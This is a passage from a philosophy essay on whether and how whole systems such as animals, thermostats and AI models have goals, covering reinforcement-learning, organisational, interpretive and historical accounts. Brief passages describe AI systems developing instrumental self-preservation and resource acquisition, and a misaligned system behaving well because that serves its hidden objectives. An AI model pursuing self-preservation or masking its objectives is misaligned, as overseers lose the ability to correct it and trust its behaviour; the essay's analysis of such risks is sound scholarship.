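Shea's task functions gave no way to judge whether an antelope that stays in cover all day has done well, but Butlin's account does. If safety and food both contribute to one total reward, then hiding is a mistake whenever leaving cover would have brought more reward over the whole episode. Haas describes evidence that human brains compare options in something like a common currency. For example, people value a sum of money less when they have to do more demanding mental work to get it, and researchers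 can find signs of this in brain activity. A 2023 report on consciousness in AI by Butlin and colleagues, which *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) discusses, gives special weight to flexible responses to competing goals in its list of the signs of agency.

We can use a common total to settle a conflict only if we know how far ahead to count. In the example, the machine comes to prefer a2 only if γ is above 0.1. If γ were 0.05, its estimate for a2 would still reflect what comes after a2, but would settle at 0.5, so the machine would choose a3 and earn 1 instead of 10. That is a failure if its goal is total reward, but a success if its goal is reward discounted at that rate. An engineer can tell us which goal the machine was meant to have, but we can't identify the antelope's goal this way because nobody chose a discount factor for it.

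Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, hold that we can understand all goals and purposes as the maximisation of expected cumulative reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists this "reward hypothesis" among the dogmas of the field. Butlin's account doesn't depend on this hypothesis. It requires that a system with a goal has learned through a process that promotes some kind of feedback, and he allows that people have goals in other senses too.

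Butlin needs an account of what reward is in animals. In a video game, the score comes from outside the player. Haas reports an argument by the neuroscientists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield that nature has no such external reward. They argue that the taste of an apple is only a sensation until the animal treats it as good, so rewards must come from within. This fits awkwardly with Butlin's five elements, in which feedback comes from the environment. He could say that the environment supplies the taste and that evolution has equipped the animal to treat it as a reward, which is one of the explanations Haas considers. Another is that people also set targets for themselves, such as getting married or going to graduate school, and that reward depends on how close they are to those targets. In that case the target comes before the reward, so the person cannot have acquired that goal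 by learning from reward.

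## Self-maintenance as the goal of a living whole

An animal that treats the taste of an apple as good is usually right, because it needs the sugar to stay alive. Defenders of the organisational account think that an organism's goals, and the functions of its parts, come from present needs like this one.

Living bodies consist of soft material that constantly breaks down, so they have to keep repairing and replacing their parts. Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, contrast a cell with a rock. The rock's molecular lattice holds it together long after the magma that formed it has cooled. The rock does no work to remain a rock, and if you split it you get two smaller rocks. A cell holds together only because of processes still going on inside it. It does work to obtain energy, which it uses to repair itself, and if you cut it at an arbitrary point it usually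 collapses into its chemical constituents. Christensen and Bickhard call systems like the cell "autonomous", meaning that they help create the conditions they need to exist.

### How a heart helps to maintain itself

Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, makes the idea more precise with the notion of "closure of constraints". A constraint is a material structure that makes a process possible by limiting how it can go, while staying unchanged itself during the process. A pipe constrains the water that flows through it, and an enzyme constrains the reaction it catalyses. In a living system, unlike a set of pipes, constraints act on the processes that produce and maintain other constraints. Closure occurs when each constraint depends for its existence on another in the system that also depends on it, directly or through further constraints.

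The circulation of the blood shows how this works:

1. The heart and blood vessels drive and channel the blood, and one circuit of the blood leaves them much as they were.
2. The blood carries oxygen and nutrients to cells all over the body, including those of the gut and the muscles used in breathing.
3. The gut and the breathing muscles are constraints too, because they make it possible to take in food and air.
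4. The heart's own tissue wears over time, and its cells use the oxygen and nutrients to repair it.

The heart exists today partly because it was pumping last month. This is a consequence etiology, but it operates within one life rather than over many generations.

Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich argued in 2017 that a system organised like this has a goal because its activity contributes to the conditions of its own existence. The goal is to maintain those conditions, or at least the ones it can influence. A plant needs sunlight, for example, but maintaining the sun is not one of its goals because it can't affect the sun. The goal belongs to the whole system, and the functions of the parts follow from it. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, define functions as causal relations subject to closure. Roughly, a trait has a function if it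 helps to maintain the system's organisation, if that organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait, and if different parts of the system contribute in different ways. The heart's pumping meets these conditions, but its thumping noise does not because it doesn't help to maintain the organism.

Mossio and Bich use the same circle to distinguish organisms from artefacts. An organism has an intrinsic purpose because its activity helps to keep it in existence. A knife's purpose is extrinsic because it is a purpose for the person who made or uses the knife, and cutting blunts the knife rather than helping to keep it in existence. A ball in a bowl has no intrinsic purpose, since lying at the bottom does nothing to sustain it. This explains why the ball has no goal better than Nagel's answer did, because it doesn't depend on how the forces are related.

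Bich now thinks that the 2017 account was too narrow. It describes a system that either produces its own parts or does not exist. Real organisms also control what they do as conditions change, for instance when several parts of the body react together to keep its temperature within limits. Bich therefore bases purposes on this regulatory control, not on self-production alone. The change should also make it easier to say what failure is. An animal that regulates its temperature badly is failing while it is still alive, whereas if a system could fail only by ceasing to exist, nothing would be left to have failed.

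### The case against selection history

One of Christensen and Bickhard's arguments against basing norms on natural selection is that selection can favour a mutation only if it is already useful to the organisms that have it. Being useful is a way of being good, they argue, so some norms must exist before selection begins. A defender of selected effects can reply that the mutation only has to cause its bearers to leave more offspring, which is an ordinary causal fact. I think this answers the charge of inconsistency. But the defender must then deny that the mutation was good for its first bearer in any sense that sets a norm, which some people will find hard to accept.

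They also object that, if history constitutes functions, functions have no effects. Millikan accepts that an accidental molecule-for-molecule double of an organ would lack the organ's function. Yet the double would do exactly the same things. By contrast, whether a process helps keep an organism going makes an obvious difference to what happens next.

The argument most relevant to whole systems concerns how serious a failure is. Heart failure kills an animal. A mildly short-sighted primate might miss some fruit and lose some social standing, or it might lose nothing if it has good hearing and powerful allies. The selected-effects theory counts both conditions as malfunctions but does not rank them by severity. Christensen and Bickhard judge how much a failure matters by tracing what else in the organism depends on the process. Every process in the body depends on cell metabolism, which depends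 on circulation, whereas much less depends on perfect sight. They point out that measuring severity by the strength of past selection would still not show how much a failure matters to a particular animal in its present circumstances.

Christensen and Bickhard's account also copes well with parts that do several jobs. Passengers who sit still on long flights can develop blood clots, because moving the legs helps circulate the blood. It is unclear whether selection ever favoured calf muscles for this. On their account, the muscles serve this function anyway, because they help meet the body's need for circulation. The basic dysfunction when a heart stops is also that this need goes unmet. But they distinguish serving a function from having one, and they accept that history may help explain what it is for a part to have a function. They therefore object to the claim that history is the basic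 source of norms, not to every use of history.

### Goals within a web of habits

Survival does not explain very well why somebody would leave a party to look for a particular drink. Barandiaran and Rama address such cases by applying self-maintenance to behaviour. A habit maintains itself because each repetition strengthens the bodily structures that make the next one likely. A single habit is more like a parasite than a person, but habits also come to depend on one another. Barandiaran and Rama think that a complex web of habits forms an identity with its own conditions for persisting. The overall goal of behaviour is to maintain this web.

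Particular goals are attractors that come and go within the living whole. But a state can't be a goal just because it is an attractor, since death would then be the ultimate goal of every living thing. Barandiaran and Rama therefore also require each goal to be a means to some wider goal in a nested structure.

In their example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a favourite highball glass. There is no ginger ale in the fridge or the pantry, and the nearby shop doesn't have the right brand, but a café does, and the guest finds the glass beside the host's sink. After each failure, the guest tries another means of reaching the same goal. If every attempt had failed, the guest could have given up on ginger ale and found another way to feel at ease with friends.

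Whether a system's behaviour is goal-directed depends partly on what it would do after failing. It might adjust its approach, try something else, or abandon the goal in a way that makes sense given its other goals. A shocked soldier who keeps pulling the trigger of an empty gun does none of these things, and Barandiaran and Rama do not count this repetition as goal-directed.

Barandiaran and Rama apply the account to a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget described in infants of about 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the infant watches, but after a delay of a few seconds the infant searches at A again. More trials at A make the error more likely. Infants do much better if they stand for the B trials instead of sitting, and they do not reliably make the error when the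 task is only to look. Barandiaran and Rama conclude that the habit of reaching towards A is in tension with the goal of getting the toy, and that the error is a failure to coordinate the two.

This description of the error is plausible, but it assumes that success means finding the toy. The same account says that a habit has the goal of repeating itself, and by that standard the reach towards A is a success. To call the reach a mistake, one would need to show that finding the toy does more to maintain the infant's whole web of habits than reaching towards A does, and this isn't obvious.

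The biological version of the account more easily explains why a hungry antelope may be wrong to stay in cover all day. Hiding is a mistake if starvation has become a greater threat to its survival than predators are. But a heavy smoker's habits may sustain one another well while they destroy the smoker's lungs. The body and the web of habits are then two different things to maintain, and Barandiaran and Rama leave aside how the norms of one carry over to the other.

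### Machines with ends from outside

Butlin holds that the game-playing program DQN has a goal because of how it learns. On the organisational account, DQN has no goal of its own, since a high score does nothing to keep the network in existence. Barandiaran and Rama say that designers and users assign an artefact its goals, and that failing to achieve them typically has no consequences for the machine.

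Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply this approach to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They use three conditions for agency, and a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all of them:

- **Individuality:** the system produces or sustains itself. The bacterium's metabolism makes its own components and the membrane around them.
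- **Normativity:** the system's own needs determine what is good or bad for it. Sugar keeps the bacterium going and some other chemicals damage it.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings. The bacterium moves itself up the sugar gradient.

A language model depends on people and their equipment to make and maintain it. Its norms also come from outside, from the measure of error that engineers use to train it. Barandiaran and Almendros give a more mixed verdict on interactional asymmetry. A model needs a prompt to start, but it also takes in its own output as input, and engineers can add memory, planning and tools that let it control more of what it does. They describe its activity as "purpose-structured", because it learned from text that expresses people's purposes, and "purpose-bound", because further training keeps it within limits that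 make sense to people. In their view, neither gives the model a purpose of its own.

The individuality condition does not depend on how capable a model is. Even a model that wrote better programs than any human would not be maintaining itself by writing them. The account also does not require a biological body. Christensen and Bickhard count cities as autonomous systems, so a machine that built and repaired itself could presumably have goals of its own.

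Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, also denies that present AI systems have intrinsic ends, but argues from Aristotle. For Aristotle, natural things have an internal source of change and artefacts do not. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Fourie regards AI systems as complex artefacts whose ends people impose through design, training and use. People may impose different ends on the trained model and on the service built around it, and these ends can conflict.

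An imposed end can still explain much of what an artefact does. Fourie uses Aristotle's hypothetical necessity, which is what must be so if a certain end is to be achieved. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams. Likewise, if an AI system is to achieve some end over a long period with limited resources, it may have to acquire resources, even though nobody gave it that goal. AI safety researchers call such intermediate aims "instrumental goals" and count self-preservation among them. Fourie thinks some behaviour that looks like this will also arise by accident, when training, users' requests and circumstances combine in ways nobody expected. The practical conclusion is that people should manage instrumental goals, for instance by shortening the period over which a system plans, rather than expect to remove them like bugs.

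"Necessary" is often too strong here, because a system may have several ways to achieve its end, some of which may need few resources. But the argument does show that self-preserving behaviour does not prove that a system has an intrinsic goal. On the organisational account, an organism finds food in order to go on existing, whereas Fourie's artefact would go on existing in order to do something that somebody else chose. The two might behave alike from the outside.

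### Panic attacks that keep themselves going

In *Against Organizational Functions*, Garson (2017) argues that the organisational account has the same problem as Wright's analysis, which gave a function to a hose leaking gas. Candle flames and hurricanes also maintain themselves, yet their parts do not seem to have functions. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno exclude flames by requiring that different parts make different contributions. Gerhard Schlosser, another defender of the approach, requires a system to be able to maintain itself by different means in different conditions. This excludes the hose, whose only means is giving off gas.

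Garson replies with the example of panic disorder. A person feels light-headed in a yoga posture, takes this for the start of a heart attack and panics. Afterwards the person watches for unusual sensations, which makes further attacks more likely, and avoids yoga, so never learns that the posture was harmless. The attacks, the vigilance and the false beliefs sustain one another, each in a different way. The example meets both Schlosser's requirement and the one about different contributions, but it seems wrong to say that panic attacks have the function of making people vigilant.

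A natural response is that only contributions to the whole organism count, and panic disorder does not usually help anyone survive. Garson objects that the account was meant to apply to self-maintaining systems in general, and that some of its defenders say the parts of ecosystems have functions. He accepts that something harmful to us, such as a tumour, can have parts with functions, but he denies that contributing to its own persistence is enough to show that it does.

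Defenders of closure could also reply that the panic system produces very little of what it needs. The beliefs and the vigilance may sustain each other, but the rest of the body feeds and repairs the brain cells on which both depend. This seems a good reply for Bich, but Barandiaran and Rama can't easily use it, because a web of habits depends on the body in the same way. They would have to say that panic disorder is too small a part of a person's life to count as an identity, which may not be true in severe cases.

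### Reproduction and self-sacrifice

Closure within one life explains why an organism has a heart, but not why a bee has a sting or why organisms have traits that serve only reproduction, since these do nothing to keep themselves in existence. Garson reports that Saborido and colleagues responded in 2011 by extending the self-maintaining system to include a lineage of organisms. Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, argue that this turns the account into a version of the etiological view it was supposed to replace. If a sting has its function because earlier stings helped to produce the bees that have stings today, its function depends on history.

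Mossio and Saborido, in *Functions, organization and etiology*, reply that this objection rests on a misunderstanding of closure. They see closure as a pattern of mutual dependence that can be described without reference to time, so ascribing a function does not require looking back along a lineage. This keeps history out of the definition, but the account was also meant to explain why a trait exists, and it's difficult to see how a timeless pattern could explain that without some story about which bees produced which. The objection is less serious for the heart. Bich himself says that evolutionary and organisational accounts both involve a circle in which a thing's existence depends on its effects, and that they differ over where that circle is found.

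Behaviour that ends the individual's life is a harder problem for whole-system goals. A male spider that approaches a female and gets eaten has failed completely if his goal is to maintain himself. Christensen and Bickhard regard a species as an autonomous system too, sustained by reproduction. On this view, the spider's behaviour succeeds by the standard of maintaining the species, but he has still failed to maintain himself.

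A defender could accept this and say that reproduction is not a goal of the individual. But then a bird that exhausts itself feeding its chicks is working against its own goal, even though feeding them is what it pursues most persistently. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that feeding chicks is part of the bird's web of habits, so the bird maintains itself in that sense by feeding them. That reply doesn't work for the male spider, because his habits end when he dies.

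## Goals as a way of interpreting a system, and the demand for unity of purpose

A biologist can make sense of the male spider by treating him as if he wanted offspring more than he wanted to live, because he does what an agent with that preference would do. Some philosophers think that having a goal amounts to little more than this, so they hold that a whole system has a goal if treating it as an agent with that goal predicts or explains its behaviour well.

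### The intentional stance

The best-known version of this view comes from Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, who compares three ways of predicting what a thing will do:

- **The physical stance** relies on what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. A cook takes it in expecting a pot left on the stove to burn.
- **The design stance** assumes that the thing will work as its design requires. You can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.
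- **The intentional stance** treats the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and its purpose, and what it ought to want. Then you predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

A chess computer won't take your knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. You can predict this without knowing anything about the program, because you know the computer "wants" to keep its rook.

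Dennett uses the strategy freely. He says that a clam keeps its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed, and that a gardener in a place with late storms should plant apple trees that are cautious about concluding that it is spring. Such descriptions seem to fit anything, even a lectern, which behaves exactly like an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew that it would stay put, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power.

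One objection to that answer is that predictive power depends on who is predicting. An engineer can predict a thermostat's behavior without the intentional stance. Robert Nozick imagined Martians so clever that they could predict ours without it too, working out every movement on Wall Street from the positions of particles. It would be odd if people had goals from our point of view but not from the Martians'.

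Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern if they didn't see what different movements have in common. Suppose they predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. Countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. So we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to machines, arguing that if explaining AI systems as agents is useful, perhaps even indispensable, that is at least good evidence that they really are agents.

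Dennett accepts that two different sets of beliefs and desires might predict a person's behavior about equally well, and that there would be no further fact about which set was right. He expects this to matter little for creatures as complicated as people. A simple thermostat could control the water in a tank just as well as the heat in a room, so there is hardly any reason to say that its states are about heat. As the device gains eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop around for fuel, it fits fewer other jobs.

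The view can easily ascribe goals to wholes, since it attributes the desire to win to the chess computer and not to one of its circuits. It is less clear that the view provides a standard of success. Like definitions based on present behaviour, it seems to imply that a faulty thermostat wants whatever temperature it now holds. Dennett can reply that we should attribute the desires a thing *ought* to have, and that a thermostat ought to want the temperature set on its dial. But then we need to know the thermostat's purpose before we can interpret it.

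### What biologists mean when they attribute goals

Okasha examines three debates in which biologists attribute goals, and he reaches a different verdict on each.

One debate, in which Nagel took part, was about goal-directed processes. Its stock examples included a tadpole turning into a frog, a salamander growing a new limb and a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched. These all reach an endpoint reliably, but they work so differently that you can understand one without learning anything about the others. Psychologists have also found that people tend, from an early age, to see purposes where there are none. Okasha therefore takes seriously a "projectivist" view, on which these processes have nothing in common except that they remind us of somebody trying to do something. He thinks we could resist this conclusion if the processes shared an internal feature, most plausibly a state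 that represents the endpoint and helps to bring it about. But it is controversial whether a tadpole's genes, for example, represent a frog.

Students of animal behaviour ask the narrower question of whether an animal acts because of something like a desire. A piping plover leads an approaching predator away from its young by pretending to have a broken wing, and adjusts its display to where the predator is. Carolyn Ristau argues that the plover wants to draw the predator off. *Portia* spiders take clever-looking detours during which they cannot see their prey, but experiments show that they choose each turn by a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view. Okasha thinks that some animals probably have goals in this sense, and that describing the spider as a planner would obscure how it hunts. Dennett could accept the point about the spider, since the experiments presumably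 worked by finding situations in which a planner would have behaved differently.

Finally, evolutionary biologists often describe organisms *as if* they had goals. They might say that worker honeybees eat the eggs of other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. "Want" here refers to the evolutionary function of the egg-eating and doesn't imply that bees have such a thought. This raises the question of why biologists don't just talk about functions.

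According to Okasha, functions belong to traits, but only a whole organism can want something. A meerkat's alarm call has a function, for example, while the meerkat itself "wants" to warn the others. This way of talking assumes that the organism's traits evolved because they all contributed to one overall goal, an assumption Okasha calls unity of purpose. He takes the goal to be the organism's fitness, perhaps including the help it gives to relatives that share its genes.

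### Flies, ants and mice at odds with themselves

Unity of purpose means that an agent's goals fit together, or at least do not clearly conflict, and that its actions tend to further those goals. Everyone falls short of this sometimes, but if a person falls too far short, we can no longer say what they are trying to do. Okasha gives three examples of organisms that fall short in a similar way.

In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a form of the X chromosome whose genes stop them from producing sperm with a Y chromosome, so they have far fewer working sperm than other males. The trait evolved because it benefits the X chromosome, much like the segregation distorter gene that was a problem for the selected-effects theory. In these males, courtship works towards leaving more offspring, while sperm production works against it.

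An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may swallow it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant's foraging helps the ant and its climbing helps the fluke, so the ant behaves as if it had two incompatible goals.

For a third, imaginary example, suppose a gene makes female mice kill any of their pups that lack a copy of it. Such a gene could easily spread, and biologists could explain why. But they couldn't explain the killing by what the mouse "wants", because killing pups leaves her with fewer surviving offspring.

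Biologists can explain why each trait in these examples evolved, but they can't combine the explanations into an account of one agent with one aim. So selection can give an organism many parts with functions without giving it a single goal that they all serve. Whether it has such a goal depends on how well its genes' interests coincide. They usually coincide quite well, because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing conflict. For example, the process that forms sperm and eggs normally gives both copies of a gene an equal chance of being passed on, so a gene's success depends mostly on the organism's.

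Okasha concludes that treating organisms as agents captures a real unity of purpose that talk of functions alone would miss. The male spider has this unity even though his approach to the female kills him, because that approach and his self-repair both serve the goal of leaving offspring. Still, Okasha regards this way of talking as a valuable heuristic and usually a metaphor, and the spider does not literally want offspring.

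### Agency relative to a frame

Some AI researchers take the role of the interpreter further. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can only ever say whether something is an agent relative to a frame of reference. They start from conditions like those that Barandiaran and Almendros apply to language models. An agent has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts what it does in the light of that goal. For each condition, they argue, an observer has to make a choice before there is any answer about whether the system meets it. These choices make up the frame:

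| Condition | What the observer chooses | Why the answer can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | where the system ends | A stick may count as part of the person using it or as part of the surroundings |
| Source of action | which causal variables to include | One set of variables can reveal an agent where another set does not |
| Goal | what makes a goal meaningful | A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock |
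| Adaptivity | which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself never changes |

If whether a system meets each condition depends on the frame, then whether it is an agent does too.

The argument about goals draws on attempts to infer a system's reward from its behaviour. A reward function that gives zero for everything fits every system that makes decisions, because all behaviour earns the same total and so is optimal. Behaviour alone therefore never shows that a system is pursuing anything in particular. Researchers address this by adding a principle, such as a preference for simpler reward functions. Abel and colleagues count any such principle, including Dennett's test of usefulness, as part of the frame.

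Even if the argument succeeds, it makes agency relative to a frame, not unreal. The speed of a passenger walking down a moving train is also relative to a frame, but nobody concludes that the passenger has no real speed. Physicists, however, can say exactly what a frame is and convert a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues do not yet have a precise definition of a frame or a formal proof of their claim. They also leave open how to choose between frames.

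They also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that somebody has to make them. This is plausible for the stick but much less so for the rock, because supposing that a rock wants to convince us of something predicts nothing we didn't already expect. Dennett excluded the lectern for the same reason.

### Mice, cheese and a thousand networks

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether agency can be measured, rather than what it is. Researchers look for goals either in a system's behaviour or in its internal states, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither method measures them objectively.

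Their main example of the behavioural method is a measure that Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. By this measure, a mouse in a maze has the goal of getting cheese to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it makes the best ones for getting cheese. The score is lowest for a mouse that wanders at random and highest for one that always takes the uniquely best turn.

If there is no cheese, no route is better than any other, so a mouse searching desperately for cheese gets the same score as one that is just wandering. If the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, the mouse's behavior can't show whether it wants to reach the black hole or doesn't care. In both cases, the measure fails to separate having a goal from being able to affect whether one reaches it. Rajcic and Søgaard think researchers can probably fix this,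 for instance by first finding out what a system can do and then seeing how far it uses those abilities for a given task.

They think other difficulties are more fundamental. The mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might want the cheese now or be content to save it for later. We could test some of these possibilities, but the list is endless. Other agents add a further difficulty. Suppose two mice are competing for the cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The mouse that walked away may be bluffing, or it may just have a poor sense of smell. To choose the best response, the first mouse has to model the second, which may in turn be modelling the first, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

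Identifying a system's goals from its internal states avoids some of these problems but creates new ones. Different systems can pursue the same goal through entirely different internal states, so a test that works on one may fail on another. A goal may also depend partly on the system's surroundings. For example, a mouse could learn to search for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow.

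Rajcic and Søgaard support the first of these points with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into classes. They also trained a program, called a probe, to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither a linear nor a non-linear probe did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals in any form that a probe can detect directly.

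The experiment supports this conclusion less than it seems to. Two networks can do the same thing with very different weights, so raw weights are an unpromising place to look for goals, and other researchers have instead trained probes on a network's activity while it runs. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the fault may lie in their probes. More fundamentally, the networks were classifiers, like AlexNet, and on Butlin's account they had functions but no goals for the probes to find.

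Rajcic and Søgaard hold that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a particular model fits a particular system. They would rather let AI systems act in realistic simulations and observe what patterns of behaviour emerge, without assuming that inner goals cause them. Dennett could accept most of this, since he thinks it is an objective matter how well an interpretation fits. Also, if a calculation is too large for us to carry out, that reflects our limits more than it reflects anything about the mice, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves warn against treating what we can't measure as absent.

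Other researchers still combine behavioural evidence with evidence from a system's internal representations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason not to rely on behaviour alone. A system with the wrong objectives may behave well because good behaviour serves those objectives.

### Food and friends at a buffet

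All these interpretive views require a system to be fairly coherent before anyone can attribute goals to it. Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that philosophers who reject such views need to add this requirement to their own accounts.

His example is a guest at a buffet who wants to eat and also wants the respect of friends, who will think less of anyone who gorges. Suppose the guest refuses a second helping to keep their respect, piles up a plate a minute later, and then leaves it untouched out of embarrassment. The guest ends up hungry and embarrassed. At each moment, the guest may have calculated perfectly how to get food or how to impress people, but the guest did not weigh the two goals against each other in a stable way, so each action undid the one before.

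An interpreter would struggle to attribute any goals to someone who always behaved like this, because no settled set of desires would predict what they did next. The interpretive view therefore already includes the demand for coherence, so its defenders hardly need to mention it.

Realists think representations are real internal states and can ascribe them one at a time. On Shea's theory, for example, the guest's brain could contain one state that represents food as something to get and another that represents respect that way, even if the two work together badly. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, describe this as ascribing representations piecemeal, and suggest that realists should perhaps learn from their opponents to ascribe them to agents *en bloc*.

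Shea distinguishes these approaches with two terms. Accounts of *outcome-directedness* are based only on behaviour, such as how reliably a system achieves a result, while accounts of *goal-directedness* also include the internal representations that produce the behaviour. Nagel's generation used "goal-directed" more broadly, for anything with enough plasticity and persistence. Shea argues that accounts of outcome-directedness ensure a certain amount of coherence, since a system that keeps undoing its own work will not reliably achieve much. Accounts of goal-directedness do not explicitly require coherence.

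Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that sophisticated mechanisms for pursuing goals can help make a system coherent, but don't guarantee it, because more complex ways of choosing what to do also give the system more ways to work against itself, as people often do. He therefore treats agency as having several dimensions, one of which is how well a system's mechanisms keep its goals consistent. Engineers who want to build AI agents will have to supply these mechanisms, either in the design or through training.

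This improves on the account of task functions, which let one animal have many tasks but gave no way to judge the animal as a whole. If an antelope leaves cover, runs back before eating anything and then sets out again, it has taken the risk without getting any grass. We can now say that the antelope as a whole is doing badly, not just that it is failing at one of its tasks.

But coherence only requires the antelope to weigh food against safety consistently, whatever the weights are. An antelope that always put safety first would be consistent, even though it would starve. To say that its weights were wrong, we need a standard, such as fitness in Okasha's account or total reward in Butlin's. Unity of purpose therefore looks more like a condition for having one overall goal than an explanation of what gives a system that goal.

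### What a history can settle

Dennett himself gives history an important place. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett 1988) describes a vending machine that was built to accept American quarters and is then moved to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas were for some years struck from the same metal stock, so the machine cannot tell the two coins apart. It works as before, but if the local drinks company chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, accepting an American quarter is now a mistake. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa means nothing until somebody notices that the machine is useful and starts using it to detect them.

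Dennett agrees that what a thing was selected for bears on what counts as its mistakes. But he denies that there is any deeper fact behind this, and he says the same about people. He thinks we have to interpret even natural selection to say what it has selected for, and interpretation always leaves room for more than one answer.

Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, reverses the order of explanation by asking why we should expect something that has behaved rationally so far to go on doing so. If you saw one corner of a sheet of paper, and the marks on it matched the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm, you would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city only if you thought somebody had drawn a map. Likewise, a few rational-looking actions are a good guide to the next one only if something has shaped the system to behave rationally. On this view, the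 intentional stance works because of the system's history. Dennett says something similar when he explains the stance's success by pointing out that evolution designed us to be rational.

This doesn't quite show that the history is what makes the goal real. A mechanism that now produces rational behaviour is enough for predicting the system's next action, and the history may only be our evidence that the system has one. Millikan has a stronger point about interpretation. Our evidence about what happened to an animal's ancestors may support several accounts, but it doesn't follow that several things happened. She accepts that what selection favoured can be vague or ambiguous in particular cases, but denies that this vagueness spreads to everything at once, as it would if each attribution depended on interpreting the whole animal.

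A realist about history can use this against the argument from frames. The reward function that gives zero for everything fits whatever DQN does on the screen, but not how DQN learned to do it, because changes in the score shaped its weights. A thermostat stuck at 20°C has not acquired the goal of 20°C, because its makers built it to follow the dial. Nothing selected or trained the rock to roll downhill. Even the mouse that is aware only of something yellow supports the realist. If cheese rewarded its searching, its history gives a reason to say that it is after cheese.

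Abel and colleagues could answer that deciding to count history is another choice of frame. In a sense it is, since people have to decide what "goal" means. But that decision does not settle which systems have goals. People also decided what "malfunction" means, and a cardiologist still has to examine a heart to find out whether it is malfunctioning.

The realist's answer is weakest where a system's history of selection is divided. In the fruit fly, the X chromosome evolved to destroy its rivals and the fly evolved to court females, and both histories are definite. An observer with a complete record of both would know what each trait was selected for, but would still not find one goal that the whole fly was pursuing.

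## Whether a goal requires a history

Suppose two systems are identical down to the last molecule, but only one came to be that way through selection or learning. Does only that one have a goal, or do both? They would do the same things in the same circumstances, so nobody could settle the question by watching them or looking inside.

Butlin's account gives a goal only to the system with the history. Nagel's definitions depend on present behaviour, so under them either both systems have a goal or neither does. The same is true of Tugby's account based on powers and of the organisational account, at least in the version that describes mutual dependence without reference to time.

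### Swampman

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English and moves into his house, where he seems to write philosophy articles.

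Davidson denies that Swampman recognises the friends, because he has never met them. He also doubts that Swampman means anything by his words or has any thoughts. But he adds in a footnote that an artificial object could think, and that Swampman only needs time to build up a causal history with the things he talks about.

Davidson worried that Swampman has never learned anything, while Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, is more concerned that he has no ancestors. She argues that without an evolutionary history, none of his organs works properly or improperly. If his brain would make good soup for cannibals, then making soup is as much its function as thinking is. Butlin accepts a similar result for agency, so on his view Swampman is not pursuing food when he first walks to the fridge.

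This is hard to believe. In an online *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, one speaker imagines a swamp duplicate complaining that the swamp smells terrible. It seems obvious that the duplicate is thinking about the swamp around him.

Millikan argues that her position is more than a choice about how to use words. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one frog, because frogs inherit copies of the same genes and selection keeps removing harmful variants. Human psychology can generalise about people for the same reason. Swampman, by contrast, resembles Davidson because their bodies have the same structure. We can infer that Swampman has a salivation reflex because Davidson has one, but no single science covers both Swampman and people in general.

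Shea finds a gap in this argument. If Swampman fell off a cliff, he would fall just as people do, whatever his ancestry. Millikan therefore needs to explain why generalisations about thought depend on history when generalisations about falling don't. The objection seems fair, and it applies equally to generalisations about goals.

Shea argues that a newly formed swamp creature cannot succeed or fail at anything. Suppose lightning produces two macaques. One reaches for any grape it sees and gets it, while the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. Shea thinks that, at the moment they appear, nothing makes one of them correct and the other mistaken. A reliable habit alone does not make the result a success, as with his charger-seeking machine before it had a history.

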